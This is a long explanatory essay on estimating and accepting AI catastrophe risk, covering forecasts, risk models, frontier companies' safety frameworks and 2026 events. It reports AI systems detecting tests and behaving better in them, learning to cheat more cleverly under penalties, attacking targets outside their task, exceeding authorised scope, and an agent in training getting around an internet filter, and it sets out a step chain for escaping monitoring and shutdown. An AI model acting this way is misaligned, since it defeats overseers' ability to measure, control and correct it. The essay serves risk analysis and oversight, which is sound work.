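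The dashboard also covers harm from cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned AI systems at several levels of severity. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Another question is about AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to loss of control than any death toll is.

There is some reason to take these forecasts seriously, because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. But such tests mostly use questions that resolve soon. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a company in this business admits that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. The four models' forecasts are also not fully independent. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, they learned from much of the same text, and any of them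 could find the human panel's published answers through a web search.

Conditional forecasts are weaker still. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but still lagged behind the best human forecasters. A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. For example, catastrophe may look more likely in worlds with rapid AI progress partly because those worlds also have fiercer competition between countries. The institute is studying the difference between correlation and causation with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

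### Risk models that start from real attacks

Forecasters give a number without showing how they reached it. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors tried to show each step in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They applied their method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), including ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

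The modellers first estimate the yearly losses from such attacks without AI, based on the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much a success costs the victim. They then divide the attack into stages, such as getting into the network and spreading through it, and ask experts how AI would change each estimate.

Experts cannot easily estimate how much "a better model" would help a criminal, so modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly hard problems that an AI model could solve. For each level of difficulty, the experts investigated, discussed and then estimated the chance that attackers with access to such a model would complete a given stage of an attack.

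A *Bayesian network* combines the estimates in a diagram where each quantity depends on those with arrows pointing to it. When someone enters a new model's benchmark scores, the network recalculates the expected losses.

An invented example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that, without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500, the success rate to 3 per cent and the cost to $600,000, the loss becomes

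1,500 × 0.03 × $600,000 = $27 million,

or 2.7 times the baseline, although no single factor has risen by more than half.

In the nine models, AI made attacks faster and more effective and put more targets within reach, though the main cause of the increase in risk varied by type of attack. The modellers calculated losses for the best AI available at the time and for an AI that solves every problem in the benchmarks. The second figure is the highest the network can give, even for a far more capable later AI, because no AI could score higher on the benchmarks.

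Cybercrime suits this method because it was common before AI. The method also suits biological attacks, though there is less data on them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist initially put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, and at 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Critics can dispute the 0.3 per cent, but the specialists could start from accidents and attacks with pathogens that happened before AI.

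Loss of control over AI has no such baseline. Its frequency without AI is zero, so multiplying it by 2.7 or any other number still gives zero. Modellers have to build the whole probability from the individual steps.

### Four uncertain steps

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces step-by-step routes to both sudden and gradual loss of control. A simplified route might have four steps:

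1. An agent tries to act outside its developers' control.
2. Their monitoring does not catch it.
3. The agent gains enough computing power and money to keep running elsewhere.
4. People cannot shut it down afterwards.

Suppose an assessor can say only that each step has a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, given that the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole chain then lies between

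0.1⁴ = 0.0001 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The assessor has ruled out only near-certainty on each step, so the answer could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to two in three. The top of that range is more than 6,500 times the bottom. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied similar steps and got a probability of more than 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that reviewers who worked through the same steps came to different totals.

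The words "given that the steps before it have happened" matter a great deal. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.1 when considered alone. An assessor who treats the steps as independent gets 0.0001. But an agent that can slip past the monitors is probably good at other things too. If an agent that takes the first step has a 0.9 chance at each of the remaining ones, the total is

0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073,

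which is 729 times higher.

Dependence between steps can also lower the total probability. If a failed escape alarms people, they may tighten security before the next one. Some members of the institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.5, the whole chain has a probability of 0.0625. If the first step alerts people and so reduces the probability of each later step to 0.2, the total falls to 0.004.

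An assessor's errors can be linked as well. Suppose the four probabilities are equally likely to be all 0.1 or all 0.9, because everything turns on how capable the agent is. Each step then averages 0.5, but the average for the whole chain is

(0.0001 + 0.6561) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33,

five times the 0.0625 that comes from multiplying the averages.

The cyber models handle this problem by asking experts about each stage, assuming the attackers have completed the previous one. The benchmark scores also help, because much of the link between stages comes from the AI's general ability, which the network holds fixed. Modellers could ask the same questions about loss of control, but the experts would have to imagine what happens after an escape that nobody has seen. Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, have investigated real break-ins at every stage.

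The number of steps in the chain also affects the result. A cautious assessor who gives 0.5 to each of four steps gets 6 per cent, while one who divides the same events into eight steps and still gives 0.5 to each gets 0.4 per cent. The second assessor should have raised the probabilities, because each step is now a smaller part of the same events, but this is easy to forget. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster, which makes the total too low.

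### What a rate in a test says about real use

Testers can directly measure only the first step in the chain. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about 8 per cent.

To turn that into a rate for ordinary use, a developer needs to know how often ordinary tasks present the same temptation. If one task in 10,000 did (an invented figure), there would be 8 unsanctioned actions per million tasks, or an average of 80 a day for a service that handled 10 million tasks a day. Developers could estimate the true frequency by sampling records of real use.

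The safeguards in the test may also differ from those in use. Breakthrough Journal, in an essay sceptical of AI doom, points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards of its commercial products in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and argues that people have extrapolated far beyond the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. A test pilot's near-crash helps engineers find the aircraft's limits, but only if the aircraft responds the same way outside test flights, and it doesn't measure the accident rate for passengers.

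AI models may behave worse in use than in tests, because a capable model can sometimes detect a test and behave better in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of tests overall, but recognises half of them and never misbehaves in those. Its rate in the other half is then 16 per cent. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the rate in the rest is about 80 per cent.

Test results that show no misbehaviour are also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. By the rule of three, 300 tests without misbehaviour support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognised 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 count and the limit rises to 10 per cent. If it recognised them all, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves outside them. Testers seldom know how many tests the model recognised, and the model's own account may not be reliable.

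A model's belief that it is being tested can also make the measured rate too high. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise might attack it more readily than in ordinary work, because attacking is the task in an exercise. So a tester who learns that a model recognises tests knows that the measured rate is unreliable, but may not know whether it is too high or too low.

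Training can widen the gap between how models behave in tests and in use. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The measured rate of cheating would then fall after training while the real rate stayed much the same. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also found that testing before release had become less reliable, according to IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026).

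The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic researchers who ran models many times on the same problems. The models' errors varied more between runs on harder problems, and the researchers predicted that advanced AI would cause something like industrial accidents more often than it would consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, the steps towards loss of control would be less closely linked, because random errors are unlikely to carry an agent through four steps in a row. Kinne objects that the researchers measured consistency on benchmarks with known right answers, which open-ended work lacks. If their finding holds outside the benchmarks, it is some evidence for the lower end of the chain's range.

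### The dispute over "p(doom)"

People in AI call the probability of a disaster that ends or ruins humanity *p(doom)*. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on any estimate of it. They republished the essay in October 2026 and wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

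Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is sound. One way is to count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but extinction by AI has none. People have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do that for asteroids because an impact is a purely physical event, but no theory predicts how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and they think that expressing it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

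Their conclusion concerns governments. They do not object to the forecasts as research or to companies using them, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. But a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and AI rules burden some people more than others, such as those who benefit from openly available models.

One reply is that nobody can avoid the number. Whenever people make a decision, they implicitly forecast what is likely to happen, as Telling the Future puts it. Suppose a safety rule would cost £50 billion and remove the risk of a £10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above

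£50 billion ÷ £10 trillion = 0.5 per cent.

A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower than the threshold, even if it has never written down an estimate. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent would support rejecting the rule, but the worried group's 20 per cent would not. If the rule cost £1 billion, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and both groups would favour it. A very rough estimate can therefore be enough to decide on a cheap precaution but no help in deciding on an expensive one.

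Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an implied probability is no better justified than a stated one, and that people who bear the cost of a measure deserve more than a hunch. That is a fair point about expensive measures, but it applies equally to doing nothing, since the people exposed to the risk could reasonably reject a hunch that it is negligible.

Others object mainly to how people discuss the estimates, rather than to how they are calculated. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts the serious discussion about AI or helps people avoid it. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Breakthrough Journal calls for more attention to how disasters could happen and less to extinction. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction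 by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to forecast events that will show within a few years who was right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk, and collected 75. The AI forecasts of graded losses serve a similar purpose, because people can observe and score the smaller losses. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

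Scoring forecasts of smaller losses would at least show which forecasters understand AI accidents in general. It would show who is right about loss of control only if the causes are similar enough. The panel expected a 50-death or $100 billion event to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A forecaster could predict those perfectly for ten years and still know no more than anyone else about whether an AI system would try to escape human control, or whether people could stop it.

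## Acceptance criteria for frontier AI

An acceptance criterion normally sets a limit that assessors compare with an estimated risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of losing control of an AI system, so most developers set a *capability threshold* instead. This is a level of ability at which a model must have certain safeguards before the company goes further. Developers test each new model against the threshold.

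### Thresholds for risk and for capability

A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Testers can check for that ability in a laboratory, but it doesn't determine the risk on its own, because such a system is more dangerous when a million customers can use it than when only twelve researchers can.

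Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it will accept. It would then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and work out which capability level would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. After that, testers would only need to measure the model's capabilities. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they judge a reactor by its core damage frequency instead of by cancer deaths.

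Like any acceptance criterion, a risk limit set in advance is harder to adjust to fit the estimate. It also helps a company divide its safety budget consistently between different dangers. But risk estimates for AI are very unreliable, and companies have a reason to produce low ones. A limit for a general-purpose technology must also weigh harm against benefits that people value differently. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Capability thresholds are easier for outsiders to verify, because repeating a test is easier than checking a probability, though a company can still cheat by testing half-heartedly and missing an ability.

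The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for computing power, classing a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can predict the number of operations before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

### Tying safeguards to abilities

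*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) works out the link between risk and capability in more detail. The developer starts with a *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches. If the risk indicator reaches a given threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level.

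Suppose a developer will accept a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that an agent escapes its control, and expects agents to make ten attempts a year. The yearly chance of an escape is roughly

attempts × share the monitor misses × chance that a missed attempt succeeds.

The developer can estimate the last factor by letting the agent try in a sealed copy of the developer's systems. For three possible results of this test, the table gives the monitor's permitted miss rate and the number of staged attempts it would have to catch, with no misses, to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence. All the figures are invented.

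| Missed attempts that succeed | Attempts the monitor may miss | Staged attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Any two of the tolerance, the ability and the safeguard determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they have to limit the ability. If the best available monitor misses one attempt in 100, Campos and colleagues would require the developer in the example to halt development once more than one missed attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and to wait until it had a better monitor.

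These results assume ten attempts a year, which is a guess. If agents made 1,000 attempts a year, the monitor would have to be a hundred times better in every row. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts for such numbers, as the modellers of AI-assisted cyberattacks did, but for loss of control the experts would have no past cases to work from.

### What the European code and OpenAI require

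The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks, including loss of control. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can give the estimate as a number, a range or a verbal description, and can present it in a risk matrix. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail. They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but each company decides what "acceptable" means.

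OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the company's public summary of how it follows the code and the document that California's law requires. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Britain's HSE also set its limit for large industrial accidents at 50 deaths, but it added a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI gives no frequency, so an outsider cannot tell how likely such an incident would have to be before the company held a model back.

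For loss of control, OpenAI has three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model can finish complex tasks but falls short of an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up.
- Tier 2: the model works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection.
- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

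OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. A model in the top tier could hide the evidence that it belongs there. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by treating the abilities it finds in tests as a minimum. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records why, and in what foreseeable conditions the reasons would no longer hold. A hazard log needs the same information so that people know when to reopen an entry.

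OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. One test for the Critical level in self-improvement is whether a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level if safeguards are inadequate.

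### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required specific safeguards at each capability threshold. Version 3, from February 2026, is looser. Anthropic will no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and complains that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions.

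The policy still has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company meets it if it builds a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a doubling means two years' normal progress in one year, rather than researchers working twice as fast. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is a fivefold speed-up relative to 2024. The baselines differ, but research that went three times as fast as both baselines could be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's.

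Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports, which outside experts review. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses loss of control with a chain of verbal claims rather than a probability. One claim is that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, including that such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models and "somewhat unlikely" given what Anthropic knows about the training of the current models.

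Several weak pieces of evidence can reasonably support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If a reader starts with even odds of misalignment and each of the four pieces reduces those odds to a third, the probability falls to 1 in 82, or about 1.2 per cent. If all four depend on one assumption, such as that the models did not recognise the tests, they may be worth little more than one piece, which would leave the probability at about 25 per cent. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

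### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for several dangers. Its misalignment levels are based on whether a model can reason about how to reach a goal in ways that people cannot monitor. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, these levels had no acceptance criteria because they were exploratory. Meta's framework at that time listed catastrophic outcomes, with concrete scenarios, for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for loss of control.

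xAI did set a numerical limit. Under its August 2025 framework, it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it believes. Unlike most companies' criteria, this one allows a clear pass or fail. But a model that lies in 49 per cent of the tests would pass, and nobody has shown how lying on this benchmark relates to the chance of losing control.

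xAI also changed its criteria at an inconvenient moment. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework appeared in August without them. ISO 31000's sequence puts the setting of criteria before the estimate of risk to prevent this.

### Twelve frameworks scored

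Stelling and her colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary treatment). The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
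|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
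| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would do worst on analysis and evaluation, which includes acceptance criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none explained how it had chosen its tolerance. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them.

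Measures against loss of control scored even lower, with a median of 6 per cent and a high of 30 per cent, for OpenAI. Cohere left self-replicating AI out of its framework because studies of it lacked mature methods. That is a fair description of the research, but immature methods aren't evidence that the risk is low.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that breaks detailed promises scores higher than one with good habits and a vague document. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, covers a broader range of conduct and gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5 per cent. The people who produced the scores for written frameworks work for SaferAI, which also helped G42 write the framework that came third. They took their criteria from a scheme that Campos and colleagues wrote at SaferAI, so companies that prefer another approach start at a disadvantage. Anthropic's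 score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 has replaced.

### Marginal risk

Several companies allow themselves to judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what is already available, instead of against a fixed level of risk. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

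A rule that limits only the risk each new model adds to those already on sale lets the total risk grow with every release. Suppose the models on sale create a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and each new model may raise that chance by up to a tenth of its current level. After 24 releases the chance could reach almost 1 in 100, even if every company has kept to the rule. The argument for the rule is still sensible. If criminals can already use a dangerous model, withholding a second one may protect nobody, and the more careful company loses customers and influence.

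A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons use one, measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI would compare a model released in 2030 with those same tools, however dangerous competing models had become.

The argument for marginal risk is also much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who cannot use one company's model will turn to another's, so the two models are partly substitutes. But an agent that escapes from a second company is a separate accident. If two companies each have an independent 1-in-100 chance of losing control of an agent, the chance that at least one does is about 2 in 100, so the second company adds nearly as much risk as the first.

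According to thezvi, Risk Reports under version 3 of Anthropic's policy should describe the total risk even when the company's own contribution is small. These reports would let governments see the total rising, but they don't require any company to stop.

### Numbers for an acceptable catastrophe

The published figures mostly define how large a harm counts, without saying how probable it may be.

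| Source | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | None given |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None given |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |
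| Campos and colleagues | Somebody uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure | 10% per year |
| Koessler and colleagues | A model's instructions help somebody obtain a biological weapon | An increase of 0.01% |

Both probabilities are illustrations, not recommendations. A 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that caused many deaths would mean a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack over ten years, which few people would accept.

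*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends in loss of control of the Earth. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed calculation before the Trinity test. The paper bases its view of the constant on games in which weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, supervision succeeded in about 52 per cent of debates but only 10 per cent of searches for a flaw deliberately hidden in code. Tegmark put the constant at about 90 per cent.

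The Compton constant is an estimate of the risk, and the paper sets no limit for it. If the limit were three in a million, the figure from the same doubtful story, Tegmark's estimate would exceed it by a factor of 300,000. The games also differ greatly from the real situation, since a company can switch off a system it doubts and need not build one so much more capable than its supervisors.

The economist Charles Jones instead derives the acceptable risk from AI's benefits. In one example from *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption about how much people value extra income, society should run the AI for about 40 years and accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If people care somewhat less about becoming very rich, the acceptable risk is far lower. One in three is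 over 100,000 times Compton's alleged limit, and the difference has nothing to do with how AI works. Even if scientists agreed on the probability of loss of control, governments could still disagree about the limit.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on what developers and governments do. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a phrase that thezvi quotes and criticises in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that a very small risk would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Because Amodei attaches no number to "very small", he and Lifland could agree on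 every fact and still disagree about whether a plan is good enough.

### Which rule decided in 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a capability threshold. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI followed both the threshold and its rule for uncertain cases as written, since it acted before it had proof.

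The threshold could not be used to determine whether the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had published no numerical standard for that and decided by judgement. Later in September, *The Next Web* reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The results show that a threshold for helping hackers can leave out the risk that a model attacks somebody on its own initiative, though they don't show how the released version behaves.

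OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding concerns how the model tends to behave, whereas OpenAI's tiers for loss of control mainly describe what a model can do. The company's general rule against deploying a model with too much remaining risk could cover the decision, but it has published no limit on how often a model may exceed its scope. An outsider could not have predicted this apparently cautious decision from the framework.

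OpenAI paused training in response to incidents more than thresholds. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training got around an internet filter, and OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. A nuclear operator might also shut down after a precursor event, but would usually know in advance which repairs would allow a restart.

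Anthropic's rating for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" during the year. On a military risk matrix, a change of level can require a more senior official to decide whether to accept the risk. No comparable published rule specified what should happen when Anthropic's rating changed.

The threshold for automated research came closer to being tested. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures, but nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's broader finding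 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible and that expectations have to count, because faster progress appears in test results only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential, so readers cannot check the basis for the decision. The threshold had also changed earlier in the year, as the August report shows.

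Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reported that the company had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the threshold may have influenced them but did not dictate them.

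The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost worthless. If six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself without people, as he supposes, the waits would add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's proposal. Neither waiting period is based on an estimate of how much a delay reduces the risk. A waiting period limits speed, and a company could observe it while the danger from each new model grew.

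### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues agree, and want the process to be democratic. Until such a process exists, they want each developer to publish its risk tolerance, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. At present, a company reveals its tolerance only through the safeguards it chooses, which few outsiders can interpret.

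Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the capability thresholds. Amodei suggests no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

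In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the survey did not measure how much risk they would accept, and people who want a limit may still disagree about where to set it. Like the residents of Eugene who wanted safer technologies, the respondents also did not have to give anything up to get what they asked for.

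California currently relies on limits that the companies write themselves. Its law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep a particular failure below 1 per cent, so cautious companies have a reason to leave numerical limits out of their frameworks until a regulator sets them.

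## Accepting a risk on the strength of a safety case

A company's promise to keep a risk "acceptable" means more if the company has to justify it to someone with the power to reject it. A *safety case* provides that justification through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several British industries require one even where a numerical limit already applies.

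### From rules to arguments

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Elsewhere, safety usually meant following detailed rules about equipment design. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s weakened trust in such rules, which did not encourage companies to assess the safety of a system as a whole.

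One of those accidents destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Workers had taken a relief valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped past the plate and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. About a year earlier, a report had warned managers that a large gas fire could prevent a safe evacuation, but they had thought such a fire unlikely.

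In 1990 Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Cullen thought a company should write the case mainly to satisfy itself that its platform was safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. A calculated accident frequency would not have been enough to show this, because it might have included the chance of a pump leaking but not how the night shift would find out that a valve was missing.

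### A small case for the chlorine tank

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a stated context. Buhl and colleagues stress that the claim must be about the outcome, because a company can follow every standard and still build something dangerous. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

The hazard log supplies much of the material for the safety case. Each entry names a hazard that the argument has to address, and its verification field points to the evidence. The log does not include the reasoning for why its entries together show that the system is safe enough, so the safety case has to add it.

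For the chlorine tank, the top claim could be that the worker's chance of dying in a burst is below the company's limit of one in a million per year. The context is this tank, one worker, the current delivery lorries and no equipment changes before the next inspection. Two sub-claims use the earlier estimates.

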